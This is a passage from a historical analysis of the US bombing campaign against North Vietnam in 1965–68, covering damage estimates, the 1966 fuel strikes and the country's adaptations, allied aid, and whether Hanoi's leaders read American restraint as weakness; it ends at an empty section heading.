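The bombing pauses of 1965 and the attack on the steel works in March 1967 were deliberate signals, though the pauses were also meant for Americans. The new targets of August 1967 were added largely because of Congress. Weather determined the timing of the first raids near Hanoi in December 1966 and helped concentrate the attacks just before the August 1967 suspension. A press leak delayed the fuel strikes. To leaders in Hanoi, all of these looked like decisions by the American government.

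Better coordination would have prevented some of the collisions between raids and diplomacy. Johnson could have told a few more people about Marigold, or started the August suspension on the day he ordered it. But a leak could have ended either contact. Commanders also resisted postponing raids during the short periods of good weather, because the next chance might be weeks away.

Thies's argument explains why Hanoi could not reliably read the finer messages. It is less helpful in explaining why Hanoi refused the broad ones, because North Vietnam's leaders understood from the start that the bombing might grow and that the Americans wanted them to stop supporting the war in the South.

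## What damage did the bombing do, and how did North Vietnam adapt?

The bombing ruined much of North Vietnam's small modern industry, cut its roads thousands of times, and killed tens of thousands of civilians. The flow of men and supplies to the South still grew from year to year. The North Vietnamese repaired the damage or worked around it, their allies sent them more than they lost, and the forces in the South needed very little from outside.

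### What the bombs destroyed

Damage figures for the campaign are rough because they rest largely on pilots' reports and aerial photographs. In *Gradual Failure*, an official history of the campaign's first two years, Van Staaveren (2002) reports that Admiral Sharp's analysts counted 1,200 bridges and 4,700 buildings destroyed or damaged in 1965. Air Force headquarters in the Pacific, assessing the same attacks, counted 500 more bridges and 2,700 more buildings, so its totals were about 40 per cent higher for bridges and more than 50 per cent higher for buildings.

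Thompson reports that the Air Force claimed to have destroyed 5,455 vehicles, 1,305 bridges and 5,938 buildings and made 19,324 cuts in roads over the whole campaign. These figures exclude the Navy. He warns against treating them as an inventory. Smoke, darkness and deception hid the results of many raids, and crews often bombed the same places again after the North Vietnamese had repaired them, so a bridge rebuilt twice could appear in the totals three times.

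North Vietnam had little industry to lose. According to *Bombing As a Policy Tool in Vietnam* (1972), Robert Biles's staff study for the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, modern industry produced only about 12 per cent of the country's $1.6 billion output in 1965. Even after lowering their standards, the Joint Chiefs listed only 24 industrial sites by the end of that year, 18 of them power stations. Apart from an explosives plant, which American aircraft had already demolished, these sites contributed little to the army.

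Thompson judges that the North lost the few industries it had hoped would help it modernise. Its railways and many of the small towns along the main routes were badly damaged, while Hanoi and Haiphong suffered relatively limited damage. The war effort took so many people away from farming that the country had to import rice. The government made little attempt to repair its power stations, apparently because it had spare capacity and could fight without them.

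The Pentagon Papers call the planners' idea of holding these plants hostage "a colossal misjudgment", but add that it had seemed reasonable at the time. North Vietnam was very poor and had made sacrifices for years to build its factories. Its leaders were probably proud of the factories but proved willing to lose them.

The usual figure of 52,000 civilian deaths comes from a review of the war by President Richard Nixon's new government in early 1969. Thompson gives an American intelligence estimate of about 50,000 for Rolling Thunder and thinks all the bombing of the North, including the raids of 1972, probably killed fewer than 100,000 people. In 1995 the Vietnamese government announced that nearly two million civilians had died in the whole war, about five times the American estimate. This gap is a reason to treat American estimates of civilian deaths with caution, though it does not show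 that the figure for the bombing is wrong, because most of those civilians died in the South.

### Aircraft, crews and money

By 24 December 1965 North Vietnam had shot down 171 American and South Vietnamese aircraft and damaged 450. Total losses had reached 376 by mid-1966. The loss and sortie figures give a rate of about seven aircraft lost per thousand attack sorties in 1965 and about three per thousand in 1967. The rate fell even though the defences grew. Crews learned to dodge missiles, and the services introduced equipment to detect and jam radar, but much of the bombing also fell on the less heavily defended southern part of North Vietnam.

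The Air Force lost 638 aircraft over the North during the whole war, including 1972. A study of 617 of these losses attributes 383 to guns and small arms, 87 to missiles and 64 to fighters. The Air Force counted 413 of its airmen killed or missing there. North Vietnam captured nearly 300 more, and rescuers saved over 350.

Estimates of the damage in dollars vary widely. A January 1969 estimate put North Vietnam's losses in buildings, equipment, military facilities and production at $770 million, while figures from December 1967 imply losses of less than $400 million by then. The CIA calculated that the United States spent $6.60 for each dollar of damage it did in 1965, and $9.60 in 1966.

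Critics of the bombing often made such comparisons. Thompson objects that each loss should be judged by how much it mattered to the war effort of the side that suffered it. This is a fair point, since $770 million was nearly half of North Vietnam's annual output and a trivial share of America's. But the objection is weaker because the Soviet Union and China largely paid for North Vietnam's losses.

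### The fuel campaign of 1966

The attack on North Vietnam's fuel was the clearest test of whether destroying one vital supply would slow the war in the South. North Vietnam had no oil wells or refineries, so nearly all its fuel came by sea from the Soviet Union to Haiphong, the only port that could easily handle large tankers. When the Joint Chiefs asked to attack the system in November 1965, thirteen sites held 97 per cent of the country's storage capacity. American aircraft had hit four of them, and the other nine were off limits. The Chiefs predicted that the North would have great difficulty recovering.

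The North Vietnamese were already preparing for attacks on their fuel supplies. Van Staaveren describes aerial photographs, available to the Chiefs in November 1965, of round-the-clock work near Hanoi to bury storage tanks in groups of sixteen to twenty, with only the vents and filling equipment above ground. Other photographs showed large numbers of fuel drums. Johnson did not decide to strike the main sites until the end of June 1966, so the North had over seven more months to disperse its fuel.

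The first raids looked like a success. The storage site outside Hanoi could hold 31,250 tons, about 17 per cent of the national total. The Air Force dropped 188 bombs on it on 29 June, leaving only two of its 32 tanks standing. Many of the Navy's bombs missed the tanks at Haiphong, and its aircraft had to go back. By 1 August, according to the chronology in *Air War in the North*, a volume of the Pentagon Papers, the bombing had destroyed 70 per cent of the large bulk storage but only 7 per cent of the dispersed storage.

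The dispersed fuel was very hard to attack. The North Vietnamese kept drums beside streams, in old bomb craters and along the streets of towns, where American aircraft were not allowed to attack them. Tankers anchored offshore and unloaded into barges, usually at night. Two delivered at least 20,000 tons this way in September. More fuel arrived already in drums, or by rail from China. In late August Sharp reported that the North still had about 66,000 tons of capacity, including 17,000 tons in places that were off limits to his aircraft. By then, air commanders were losing interest in sending large formations against small stacks of drums.

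The trucks going south also needed much less fuel than the campaign's supporters had assumed. JASON, a group of scientists who advised the Defense Department, calculated that trucks driving through Laos used only 5 per cent of North Vietnam's fuel. By the time the Joint Chiefs made their proposal, the North had imported about 170,000 tons of fuel in 1965. Five per cent of that is 8,500 tons, and the storage that survived the summer could hold more than seven times as much. North Vietnam could lose most of its fuel tanks and still keep these trucks running if it supplied them first.

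In September the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency jointly reported that the North had no evident fuel shortage and no transport problem it could not overcome. The Pentagon Papers describe an "undiminished flow of men and supplies" down the Ho Chi Minh Trail. Sharp maintained that the raids had caused temporary shortages and forced the North to use labour for dispersal. McNamara was openly disappointed and never recommended another major escalation. In January 1967 he told senators that no bombing he could contemplate would significantly reduce the movement of men and supplies.

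Van Staaveren criticises McNamara for describing the campaign as unrestricted when Haiphong stayed open to tankers and several storage sites remained off limits. The delay also clearly helped North Vietnam, since a raid in 1965 would have caught more of its fuel in large tanks. But even after such a raid, North Vietnam could still have used barges, drums and the railway from China unless the Americans had closed those routes too. Its trucks needed little fuel regardless of when the raids took place.

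### Repair, dispersal and evacuation

On 16 June 1966, American fighter-bombers destroyed the Chieu Ung railway bridge, a 700-foot span on the line from Hanoi up the Red River valley to China. The North Vietnamese reopened it within a month, and the Americans destroyed it again on 22 July.

Across North Vietnam, repair crews kept timber, steel and machinery beside the main routes so they could start work as soon as a raid ended. They replaced broken bridges with ferries, fords or temporary crossings, and built miles of bypass roads around the points where bombing could stop traffic. If a gap took longer to close, porters could carry the loads across it to vehicles waiting on the other side. Drivers travelled at night or in bad weather. The CIA estimated in March 1966 that bombers would have to hit the southern routes again every three days to keep them closed, and doubted that American forces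 could manage it that year.

McNamara told Johnson in October 1966 that North Vietnam had assigned about 300,000 people to its transport routes. By 1968 American officials thought that 475,000 to 600,000 civilians, including children, were repairing bomb damage, and that 110,000 military personnel were working in air defence.

The burden was probably lighter than those numbers make it look. The Pentagon's Office of Systems Analysis found that normal population growth met 90 per cent of the extra demand for labour. The bombing also freed 33,000 people for other jobs by destroying factories, and the evacuation of the cities made 48,000 women available to work on roads and bridges in the countryside. Many other North Vietnamese had been underemployed before the war, so they could fill craters without much loss of production.

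The evacuation was large, although the only figures come from press reports. In July 1966 foreign news sources reported that 10,000 people a day were leaving Hanoi and that 700,000 had already left. The army moved its stores out of large depots and hid them. It made grenades, mortars and small arms in workshops too small to be good targets, and imported everything heavier. The government abandoned most of the bombed factories and replaced their output with imports.

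Civilians put up with rationing, air-raid alarms and long separations. Signs of strain were visible by early 1968, including a widespread black market, a decree on "counterrevolutionary crimes" and gloomy accounts from Spaniards who had lived in the North for more than a decade. But the CIA thought people had found these hardships easier to bear under daily attack than after the raids ended. After the November 1968 halt, the official press repeatedly urged people not to relax.

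Gradual bombing made some of this easier. It started in the far south and moved north over several months, so the government could organise repairs there before the northern railways came under regular attack. Bombing pauses also let repair crews work undisturbed, and reconnaissance flights during the 37-day pause showed them rebuilding the supply routes. Clodfelter (1987), in *Air Power and Limited War*, cites a JASON finding from December 1967 that the bombing had led North Vietnam to build a better transport network, with alternative routes and fewer choke points.

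Other adaptations depended much less on the pace of the bombing. Dirt roads and trails are quick to repair whether bombers damage them over a week or a year. The small arms workshops were already suited to a country under air attack. People would presumably have fled the cities under a sudden bombardment too, though in more disorder and after more deaths.

### Guns, missiles and fighters

Van Staaveren's figures show how quickly the air defences grew in the first sixteen months:

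| | Early 1965 | Around the end of 1965 | Mid-1966 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-aircraft guns | 849 | 2,236 | 4,200 |
| Surface-to-air missiles | No known sites | About 60 sites | 20 to 25 firing battalions |
| Jet fighters | 35 | Not given | At least 63, including 13 modern MiG-21s |

The first figure for guns is lower than the estimate of about 1,400 for September 1964, probably because the two counts included different weapons. By either count, the number of guns at least tripled. There were more missile sites than battalions because crews moved between prepared positions.

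Sharp thought this build-up showed that the bombing was hurting North Vietnam. The build-up did take soldiers and weapons that Hanoi might have used elsewhere, but it also made each later step in the campaign more dangerous for American crews. Air Force losses to missiles throughout South-East Asia rose from 5 in 1965 to 28 in 1967, and losses to enemy fighters rose from 3 to 22.

The missiles were not very accurate. On 5 July 1966, their crews fired at least 26 at aircraft north-west of Hanoi and hit none. The missiles did more harm by disrupting attacks, since pilots who scattered to avoid them burned extra fuel getting back into formation.

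The slow pace helped North Vietnam most in air defence. While the Americans spent months bombing depots and bridges in the south of the country, the North imported guns, built missile sites and trained pilots around Hanoi, where Washington had forbidden most attacks. Hanoi would have asked Moscow for the same weapons after a sudden assault, but it would have had to bring them into service while the Americans bombed its airfields and missile sites.

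### Aid from China and the Soviet Union

North Vietnam received far more from its allies than it lost in the bombing. According to JASON, its allies had sent almost $600 million in economic aid and $1 billion in military aid between the start of the bombing and December 1967. By January 1969 the total had reached $3 billion, about four times the estimated damage. The Office of Systems Analysis calculated that half of one year's economic aid, or $170 million, could replace all the plant and equipment the North had lost with more modern versions.

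The figures show that losses on this scale were not going to bankrupt North Vietnam, but JASON went too far in concluding that in purely economic terms the country had made "a substantial net gain from the bombing". Much of the military aid presumably consisted of guns and missiles that North Vietnam needed because Americans were bombing it, and which did nothing for its living standards. Some of the rest would have come anyway to support the war in the South.

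China also sent people. The Americans thought about 40,000 Chinese were maintaining North Vietnam's roads and railways, but Chinese records that historians have since used point to a force of about 170,000 at its peak in 1967, including anti-aircraft units.

The JASON scientists noted that Soviet aid also made North Vietnam less dependent on China and gave it more room to manoeuvre between the two powers. The bombing's slow escalation is hard to blame for this aid. The fuel strikes had helped Hanoi get more from both countries, so a heavier campaign might have brought in more aid sooner.

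### Men and supplies going south

Infiltration increased as the bombing did:

| Year | Tons of bombs on the North | North Vietnamese sent south | American troops in the South at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 63,000 | About 35,000 | 184,000 |
| 1966 | 136,000 | 67,000 or more | 385,000 |
| 1967 | 226,000 | About 90,000 | 486,000 |
| 1968 | About 218,000 | Well over 100,000 | 536,000 |

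The infiltration figures are American estimates, and the one for 1966 is an extrapolation. Sharp reported 28,000 men in the first five months of that year, equivalent to 67,000 over a full year, and the rate was still rising. McNamara used a lower average of 4,500 a month, which he said was still more than double the rate of a year before. He estimated that the daily tonnage of supplies moving overland had grown even more, to two and a half times the earlier level.

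The bombing may still have had some effect despite these trends. Hanoi was responding to a huge American army in the South and might have sent even more men if the United States had not bombed the roads. Some intelligence officials had hoped for this kind of result, judging in July 1965 that restricting supplies over a long period might keep the communists from increasing their large-scale operations, even if it could not reduce smaller attacks.

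The forces in the South needed very little from outside, which Clodfelter gives as one of the main reasons Rolling Thunder failed. Before 1968 they fought mostly as guerrillas, who use much less ammunition than an army in constant battle. In the 1969 review, the CIA and the Office of the Secretary of Defense put their needs at 10 to 15 truckloads a day, or about 25 to 38 tons if each truck carried two and a half tons. In 1967 American aircraft dropped about 620 tons of bombs on the North every day.

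A flow this small was almost impossible to stop. The review estimated that air attacks destroyed between 20 and 35 per cent of the supplies moving through Laos. Even at the higher rate, North Vietnam could get 15 truckloads through by sending 23. It lost about 800 trucks in 1965 but imported some 2,000, and it had 10,000 to 12,000 at the beginning of 1966. The roads could also carry much more traffic, since the convoys used less than 15 per cent of the capacity of the routes under attack in late 1968.

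The Joint Chiefs and the American command in Saigon accepted most of these numbers but drew a different conclusion. They argued that North Vietnam could not replace the supplies it lost on the way, so every truckload destroyed meant less for the enemy's troops. But those troops were not running short, which weakened the argument. Large conventional attacks, like the one North Vietnam launched in 1972 with tanks and heavy artillery, needed far more supplies and were more exposed to bombing.

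The Tet Offensive severely undermined air commanders' consistent claim that Rolling Thunder limited the size of communist operations. An estimated 70,000 troops took part, attacking 36 of South Vietnam's 44 provincial capitals. In his review of 1967, Sharp had already conceded that enough men and material were getting through to sustain the existing level of combat, though he insisted that the bombing had taken a heavy toll on this effort.

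### The studies of the bombing

McNamara relied heavily on the first JASON study. At his request, 47 scientists and engineers spent the summer of 1966 examining infiltration and the bombing, and submitted four reports on 29 August. They compared the campaign's original forecasts with intelligence on what had happened since, and drew on historical and social research into how societies react to attack.

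The scientists concluded that the planners had overestimated how much the bombing would disrupt North Vietnam and persuade its leaders, and had given too little thought to how the country might recover. Earlier research had shown that a direct attack on a society tends to increase support for its government and improve its ability to make repairs. The scientists found no tangible effect of the bombing on Hanoi's will to fight, which they thought probably depended more on the course of the war in the South and on Soviet and Chinese support. They acknowledged that heavier bombing might eventually change Hanoi's mind, but saw no evidence that it must.

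They recommended instead a barrier of obstacles and electronic sensors across the infiltration routes. McNamara adopted it over the objections of the Joint Chiefs, who compared it to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that failed to stop Germany in 1940. The sensors began operating in late 1967.

The second JASON study, in December 1967, was blunter, reporting that the bombing had "no measurable effect" on Hanoi's ability to support operations in the South. It argued that the flow of men and supplies depended on what Hanoi chose to send. By then there was much more evidence, including the failure of the fuel campaign, which had been only two months old when the first study reported. Neither study could measure what North Vietnam would have done without the bombing.

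The CIA was less consistent. In late 1965 it doubted that destroying the fuel stores would do lasting harm to Hanoi's war effort. In March 1966 it favoured heavier attacks, including strikes on fuel and mines in the ports. By June it was again predicting that losing the main fuel stores would not stop Hanoi from supporting the war. The Pentagon Papers suggest that the intelligence agencies tended to adjust their estimates as pressure for more bombing grew. Because the CIA changed its position, it is hard for either side to cite it as an authority, although its June forecast proved right.

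In a study for the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, Biles assessed the whole campaign against five aims, using some 7,000 pages of the Pentagon Papers, other published material and interviews. He found that the bombing achieved only one of them, which was to make North Vietnam suffer heavily for supporting the war. It did not cut off supplies, break Hanoi's will or force a settlement, and each rise in South Vietnamese morale soon faded.

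Biles reached the same verdict as JASON and the CIA, but not independently, because much of his evidence came from their reports as quoted in the Pentagon Papers. The committee's chairman, William Fulbright, was also one of the war's best-known critics. Biles warned that the findings might not apply elsewhere, because few other countries would have North Vietnam's combination of determined leaders, generous allies, a land border with one of them and an economy with so little to bomb. He also noted that American agencies generally agreed in 1969 that Hanoi had decided to talk in 1968 partly because it wanted to end the bombing.

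## Did North Vietnam read the restraint as weakness?

North Vietnam's leaders noticed the limits on the bombing, and they doubted that the Americans would keep fighting. They based this doubt mostly on American politics and the risk of a war with China, and much less on which targets the bombers spared. Many American officers believed that Hanoi fought on because Johnson's restraint had convinced it that the United States was weak, but there is little sign that Hanoi would have given up the South if it had thought him more determined.

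### The American judgment

The most direct claim that North Vietnam read the restraint as weakness is in General Westmoreland's memoir, *A Soldier Reports*. Kort quotes him asking how anyone could have expected North Vietnam to negotiate when the bombing "communicated not determination and resolution but weakness and trepidation". Kort agrees that the pauses, the slow increases and the spared targets strengthened Hanoi's resolve.

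Westmoreland saw North Vietnam refuse to negotiate, build up its air defences and send more troops south, but he could not tell why, because he knew nothing of what its leaders said to one another. A government that thought the Americans were very determined but had decided to fight them anyway would have done the same things.

Most of the other critics Kort cites made a different complaint. General William Momyer, who commanded Seventh Air Force, objected that Washington had let the air defences grow when it could have destroyed them easily. General Phillip Davidson wrote that gradualism had led to a long war of attrition, which suited North Vietnam. The strategist C. Dale Walton argued that sparing the best targets gave the North time to disperse what it valued. All three criticisms could be right even if nobody in Hanoi doubted American resolve.

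The two arguments are easy to confuse, as the missile sites show. In 1965 McNaughton wrote to McNamara that leaving the unfinished sites alone would signal to North Vietnam not to use them. By late July, crews at the sites were shooting at American aircraft. Hanoi may have concluded that Washington was timid, or it may simply have wanted to defend its airspace and been glad that nobody had bombed the sites.

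Bui Tin, a former colonel on North Vietnam's general staff, is the Vietnamese witness American critics quote most often. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him in August 1995, and Dornan (1995) had it printed in the Congressional Record as part of *Korean War Memorial*, a speech to the House of Representatives. Bui Tin said that concentrated bombing would have hurt North Vietnam's war effort, but that Johnson had expanded the bombing in slow stages "and it didn't worry us". He also had the impression that politics had constrained American commanders.

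This is good evidence that North Vietnamese officers noticed the limits. But Bui Tin's stated reason for not worrying was that there had been plenty of time to prepare other routes and facilities, which is a point about adaptation. When the interviewer asked how the Americans could have won, he said they should have cut the Ho Chi Minh Trail in Laos and trained South Vietnam's generals better. He mentioned the bombing of the North only when asked about it. By then he was living in exile in Paris, had turned against the communist government, and was recalling events from thirty years earlier. He had been well placed to know what the army thought, but he was not among the few men who decided whether to continue the war.

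### What Hanoi expected in 1964

One conversation among those leaders comes close to supporting Westmoreland, though it took place five months before Rolling Thunder began. On 5 October 1964, Pham Van Dong met Mao Zedong in Beijing. According to the *Discussion between Mao Zedong and Pham Van Dong* (1964), Mao took recent American threats to mean that Washington did not want a big war. Dong replied that his colleagues thought so too. He said the United States had many difficulties and could not easily expand the war.

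The North Vietnamese did not conclude that they could safely defy the Americans. Dong reported that the Politburo had decided to avoid provoking the United States, to keep the war in the South at the level of "special war", and to stop it spreading north. Special war was the party's term for a war that South Vietnamese troops fought with American money, weapons and advisers. In a "limited war", American troops would do much of the fighting. Dong said North Vietnam would fight and win a limited war if it had to, but he plainly hoped to win before one started.

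The conversation appears in *77 Conversations Between Chinese and Foreign Leaders on the Wars in Indochina*, a collection by Westad, Chen and colleagues. The record is more useful than a memoir because it was made at the time and covers a private talk at the highest level. But it has gaps, and Dong had reasons to sound both confident and careful to an ally whose help he needed.

*Triumph Forsaken* (Moyar, 2006), which draws on thousands of pages of translated Vietnamese histories, makes the strongest case that American restraint encouraged Hanoi. It argues that Johnson's single small raid after the Tonkin Gulf clashes, his inaction afterwards and his peaceful election speeches convinced North Vietnam's leaders that the Americans would not fight soon. In Moyar's account, they therefore began sending large army units south in November 1964 to win the war quickly.

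The timing raises some doubts. At the October meeting Mao mentioned that Le Duan had already told him of a plan to send a division south, probably when the two met on 13 August, about a week after the American raid. Kort cites another historian who has that division moving in March 1964, before the raid. *Victory in Vietnam* (2002), the English translation of the army's official history, records that the Politburo decided in September 1964 to seek a decisive victory within one or two years. The history celebrates a war its side won, so it may make the planning look tidier than it was. Still, all this suggests that the collapse of the government in Saigon was what attracted Hanoi most, and that American inaction made the opportunity look safer.

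Moyar's argument also concerns the months when Johnson was not bombing. If Hanoi expected the Americans to stay out, it knew by the end of March 1965 that it was wrong, because American aircraft were bombing the North and Marines had landed in the South. That mistake may help explain how the war grew, but it cannot explain why North Vietnam kept fighting after the Americans intervened.

### The resolution of March 1965

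The party's Central Committee held a special meeting on 25–27 March 1965 to respond to the arrival of American ground troops. In *Hanoi and Americanization of the War in Vietnam*, Asselin (2005) uses the meeting's resolution and related party papers to reconstruct the leaders' thinking. They were worried and expected the Americans to fight savagely and inflict great suffering on both halves of the country. The committee warned that the Americans might extend the war from the South "into the North of our country".

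The committee described the South as the front line and the North as "the great rear base". The North had to send help to the South, strengthen its own defences, support the revolution in Laos and keep building its economy. In a report prepared for the meeting, economic development was still the most central of these tasks. But the leaders wanted more local production, so that provinces could feed and supply themselves if bombing cut them off.

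Asselin argues that North Vietnam's leaders had entered the wider war reluctantly. Since 1960 the party had officially ranked building socialism in the North above liberating the South. As late as 2 January 1965, the Politburo repeated an instruction to make "big efforts" to prevent a return to war and reunify the country peacefully. The leaders also worried about loyalty and discipline within the party, and expected to need most of 1965 to address this. According to Asselin, they had tried and failed to restrain the southern guerrillas.

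These documents are the best available evidence on what the leadership was thinking that spring, since officials wrote most of them for use inside the party. But a Vietnamese committee of three to five people chose which papers to publish for each year, an advisory committee edited them, and a thirteen-member council gave final approval. The party's own archives stayed closed to foreign researchers, so nobody outside could check what the editors had left out. The 1965 volume is full, but the 1966 volume has only 57 documents, so it is a poor guide to how the leaders interpreted the end of the 37-day pause or the attack on the fuel stores.

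Le Duan (1965) gave a less modest account of the party's record in *Speech Given by Party First Secretary Le Duan to the 12th Plenum*. He told the Central Committee that December that the party had launched the revolution in the South although the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev disapproved and the Chinese advised waiting. In his later article, Asselin also puts more weight on the militants around Le Duan, who defeated their more cautious rivals in late 1963 and then committed the North more deeply to the war. Both accounts can fit leaders who badly wanted the South and hoped to get it without fighting the United States, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that Hanoi went to war because it thought the Americans were weak.

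### Fear of China, limited interest or deceit

North Vietnam's leaders could explain the limits on the bombing in several ways. Johnson might have feared China and the Soviet Union, he might not have cared enough about Vietnam to do more, or the restraint might have been a trick to win over public opinion before a heavier attack. Only the second explanation amounts to weak resolve. The third implies nearly the opposite, because leaders who believed it would expect the bombing to get worse.

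In a November 1965 letter to the party's leaders in the South, Le Duan (1965), in *Thu Vao Nam [Letters to the South]*, considered an American invasion of the North possible but unlikely. He wrote that the Americans hesitated to face North Vietnam's forces and "the whole socialist faction", and that they also had to contend with a growing anti-war movement, hostile opinion abroad and allies unwilling to help them expand the war. He predicted that the United States would be "not able to use their whole strength" and would eventually accept a moderate failure to avoid a worse one.

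Le Duan knew that the United States was holding back, and he counted on it. But he was thinking mainly of the fact that it had not invaded the North, which he attributed mainly to the balance of power between the two blocs. He was largely right, since China had agreed to commit combat troops if the Americans invaded the North, and fear of a war with China was one of Johnson's chief reasons for holding back. An American president who avoids such a war may still be willing to bomb and fight below that level for years.

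The letter also contains direct evidence against the weakness theory. Le Duan thought the Americans were sending more troops because they were losing, but he added that this proved they were "more determined in clinging to the South". He told his colleagues to prepare for half a million American soldiers, close to the number that eventually came. He also expected heavier bombing and insisted that the North would defeat it "no matter how bad the damage may be". He thought heavier bombing would even help the North by turning more Americans against the war.

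Le Duan was writing to encourage commanders about to face the American army, so he had good reason to play down its strength. He claimed, for instance, that in one battle that summer the communists had lost a twentieth as many men as the Americans, which is not credible. His forecasts deserve more weight than his accounts of past victories, because southern commanders would plan around them, and telling those commanders that the Americans were about to give up would have been dangerous.

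Evidence that Hanoi saw American interest as limited comes mostly from its leaders' remarks about the American public. Late in 1965 a senior French diplomat found Pham Van Dong "obsessed" with the theory that Americans would gradually tire of the war and end it on Hanoi's terms, as the French had in 1954. Dong admitted that Hanoi could not defeat the United States outright. Ho Chi Minh told diplomats in March 1966 that winning over the American people was very important. According to Bui Tin, the leaders listened to world news on the radio every morning to follow the growth of the anti-war movement. He recalled that General Nguyen Chi Thanh, the party's senior commander in the South, considered America "wealthy but not resolute".

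Hanoi did think the Americans lacked staying power, but Dong inferred this from the French defeat, and others from protests and elections. Bui Tin gave one military reason, which was that when Johnson refused to send another 200,000 troops in 1967, Hanoi concluded that Vietnam was not important enough for the United States to call up its reserves. None of these reasons involves the pace of the bombing. A faster campaign might have impressed the Politburo, but Hanoi would still have had the French defeat as a precedent, and the bombing might well have produced more protests.

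North Vietnam's leaders generally saw the bombing pauses and peace offers as deceit. In September 1965 the government declared that whenever the Americans spoke of peace negotiations, they escalated the war further. This was roughly true of the pause in May. By August 1965 Hanoi had rejected fifteen direct and indirect American offers of talks. In December the Chinese foreign minister, Chen Yi, told his Vietnamese counterpart that both parties agreed the Americans showed no sign of wanting peace and wanted talks only to deceive the public.

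Public statements of this kind were partly propaganda, but Le Duan said much the same in secret. In his December speech, given the month the 37-day pause began, he spoke of the Americans' "phony and deceitful peace campaign" and said they wanted to get North Vietnam to the table to force concessions from it. American officials had spent that autumn debating whether a pause would look like weakness, but Le Duan, the man they most needed to persuade, already assumed that any American peace offer was a trap.

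### The spared cities

The American plan had been to hold North Vietnam's cities and factories hostage. North Vietnamese statements to foreigners in mid-1965 suggest that the country's leaders expected to lose the cities, although American aircraft had not yet attacked either of the two main ones. If the leaders had read this restraint as weakness, they should have come to believe that the cities were safe. In May, North Vietnamese diplomats in Beijing said their leaders realised that Hanoi "would probably be attacked and destroyed" and would not surrender even then. In June, the Indonesian ambassador in Hanoi reported, "They will sacrifice Hanoi, if necessary." In July, North Vietnam's ambassador to Poland said the country was ready for the destruction of its cities and economy.

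Hanoi had good reason to say such things whether or not it meant them, since the Americans might not have carried out their threat if they believed it was useless. But its preparations matched its words. An American summary in *Pentagon Papers Part VI C 1* mentions bunkers and reported plans to evacuate women and children as early as August 1964. In 1965 the government called up about 290,000 more soldiers, bringing the armed forces to 400,000, and by the middle of the year its militia had grown from 1.4 million to 2 million. It is unlikely to have accepted this disruption if it had trusted American restraint to last.

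If Hanoi's leaders already expected to lose the cities, raising p(C), the probability of loss in Pape's formula, could achieve little. The United States moved the bombing slowly towards the capital to make a future loss seem real to them, but they had apparently accepted that loss before most of the bombing took place.

### The four points and the refusal to talk

Pham Van Dong presented the four points to the National Assembly on 8 April 1965, the day after Johnson's speech at Johns Hopkins. They required the United States to stop its military operations in both North and South, withdraw, and respect the Geneva Agreement. They also required a settlement in the South based on the National Liberation Front's programme, and reunification without foreign interference.

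Asselin believes Hanoi intended the four points as terms to accept or reject, not as a basis for discussion. Dong told one French diplomat that American troops would have to leave before talks could take place. Hanoi soon also demanded an unconditional end to the bombing. In the 2005 article, Asselin notes that the party thought an "apparent" readiness to negotiate would win sympathy abroad. A settlement on the Front's programme would have replaced the Saigon government with its enemies, so Johnson could not have accepted Hanoi's terms without abandoning the purpose of the war, just as Hanoi could not have accepted his.

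North Vietnam's leaders gave several reasons for refusing to negotiate, and the most important was what had happened after 1954, when they beat the French at Dien Bien Phu and then settled at Geneva. The southern communists suffered for that settlement. After Diem stepped up his campaign against them in 1959, the party's membership in the South fell from 50,000 to 15,000 within months, and one district outside Saigon lost 994 of its 1,000 party members. Le Duan had led the party in the far south during the war against the French and had objected to the Geneva settlement at the time.

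The failure of the 1962 agreement on Laos, which Hanoi blamed on the United States and its allies, confirmed the lesson. In December 1965 Le Duan told the Central Committee that the party could not accept in South Vietnam what it had accepted in Laos, because its position was much stronger in the South. Another bargain would also have alienated the southern communists, many of whom already suspected that Hanoi put the North's interests first. In April 1965 Dong told the French representative in Hanoi that his government did not want "a Munich", meaning a dishonourable settlement to avoid war.

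The party's leaders also distrusted American motives. In the March resolution, the Central Committee held that the Americans would negotiate only to improve their military position, prepare a wider war or halt the revolution in the South. Ideology reinforced this distrust. They saw Vietnam as the front line of a worldwide struggle against imperialism, so they believed a compromise would also let down revolutionaries elsewhere.

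None of these reasons depended on thinking the Americans weak. If anything, Hanoi refused to talk because it feared negotiating while the United States was strong. In his secret speech, Le Duan said talks would have to wait until the South Vietnamese army had essentially disintegrated and communist forces had destroyed an important part of the American army, breaking Washington's will. He had not yet told even his allies about this condition. He left some room for earlier talks if they would restrain American military action, win sympathy or hide Hanoi's intentions. The North Vietnamese called this policy "Talk-Fight", according to background to the speech published by the Wilson Center.

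### What each side stood to lose

The two governments wanted the South for different reasons, and losing it would have mattered much more to Hanoi. Its leaders had devoted their lives to a revolution whose purpose was reunification, and several of the most powerful had come from the South or fought there for years. Asselin quotes the American analyst Douglas Pike, who called national unification "an indivisible objective". Vietnam could not be partly reunited under a single government, in the way that two countries can divide a disputed province.

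North Vietnam's leaders were willing to accept heavy losses. In April 1966 Le Duan told the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, that it would not matter if the war delayed socialism in the South by thirty or forty years. Bui Tin recalled Le Duan telling Mao that Vietnam would win without Chinese help but would have to sacrifice one or two million more soldiers. Le Duan was trying to impress an ally both times, and the second remark comes from Bui Tin's memory, but North Vietnam's actual losses make it hard to dismiss either remark as bluster.

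The United States was defending an ally thousands of miles away. Moyar thinks South Vietnam was still a vital American interest, because its fall would have pushed other Asian countries towards China. Johnson feared this too. But Moyar also reports that when Johnson decided in June 1965 to commit ground troops to major combat, he hoped to withdraw them fairly soon however the fighting went, because he believed a short intervention might protect American prestige as well as a long one. Johnson did not call up the reserves or put the country on a war footing.

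Washington had also made defiance less risky by assuring Hanoi, through the Canadian envoy Blair Seaborn, that it did not propose to overthrow the North Vietnamese government. The assurance was sensible, since a regime fighting for survival would have been even harder to coerce and China would have been more likely to intervene. But it also let Hanoi refuse every American demand and still expect to govern the North. Seaborn returned to Hanoi with another American message on 1 March 1965, the day before the first Rolling Thunder mission. Pham Van Dong was "too busy" to see him, so Seaborn had to give the message to a colonel.

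This difference in stakes can make an enemy's resolve seem weak even without gradual bombing. A government that cares much more about the outcome than its enemy will reasonably expect the enemy to quit first. Hanoi could have expected this even of an American president who bombed hard from the first day, as long as it also expected to survive the bombing.

### Would more resolve have changed Hanoi's mind?

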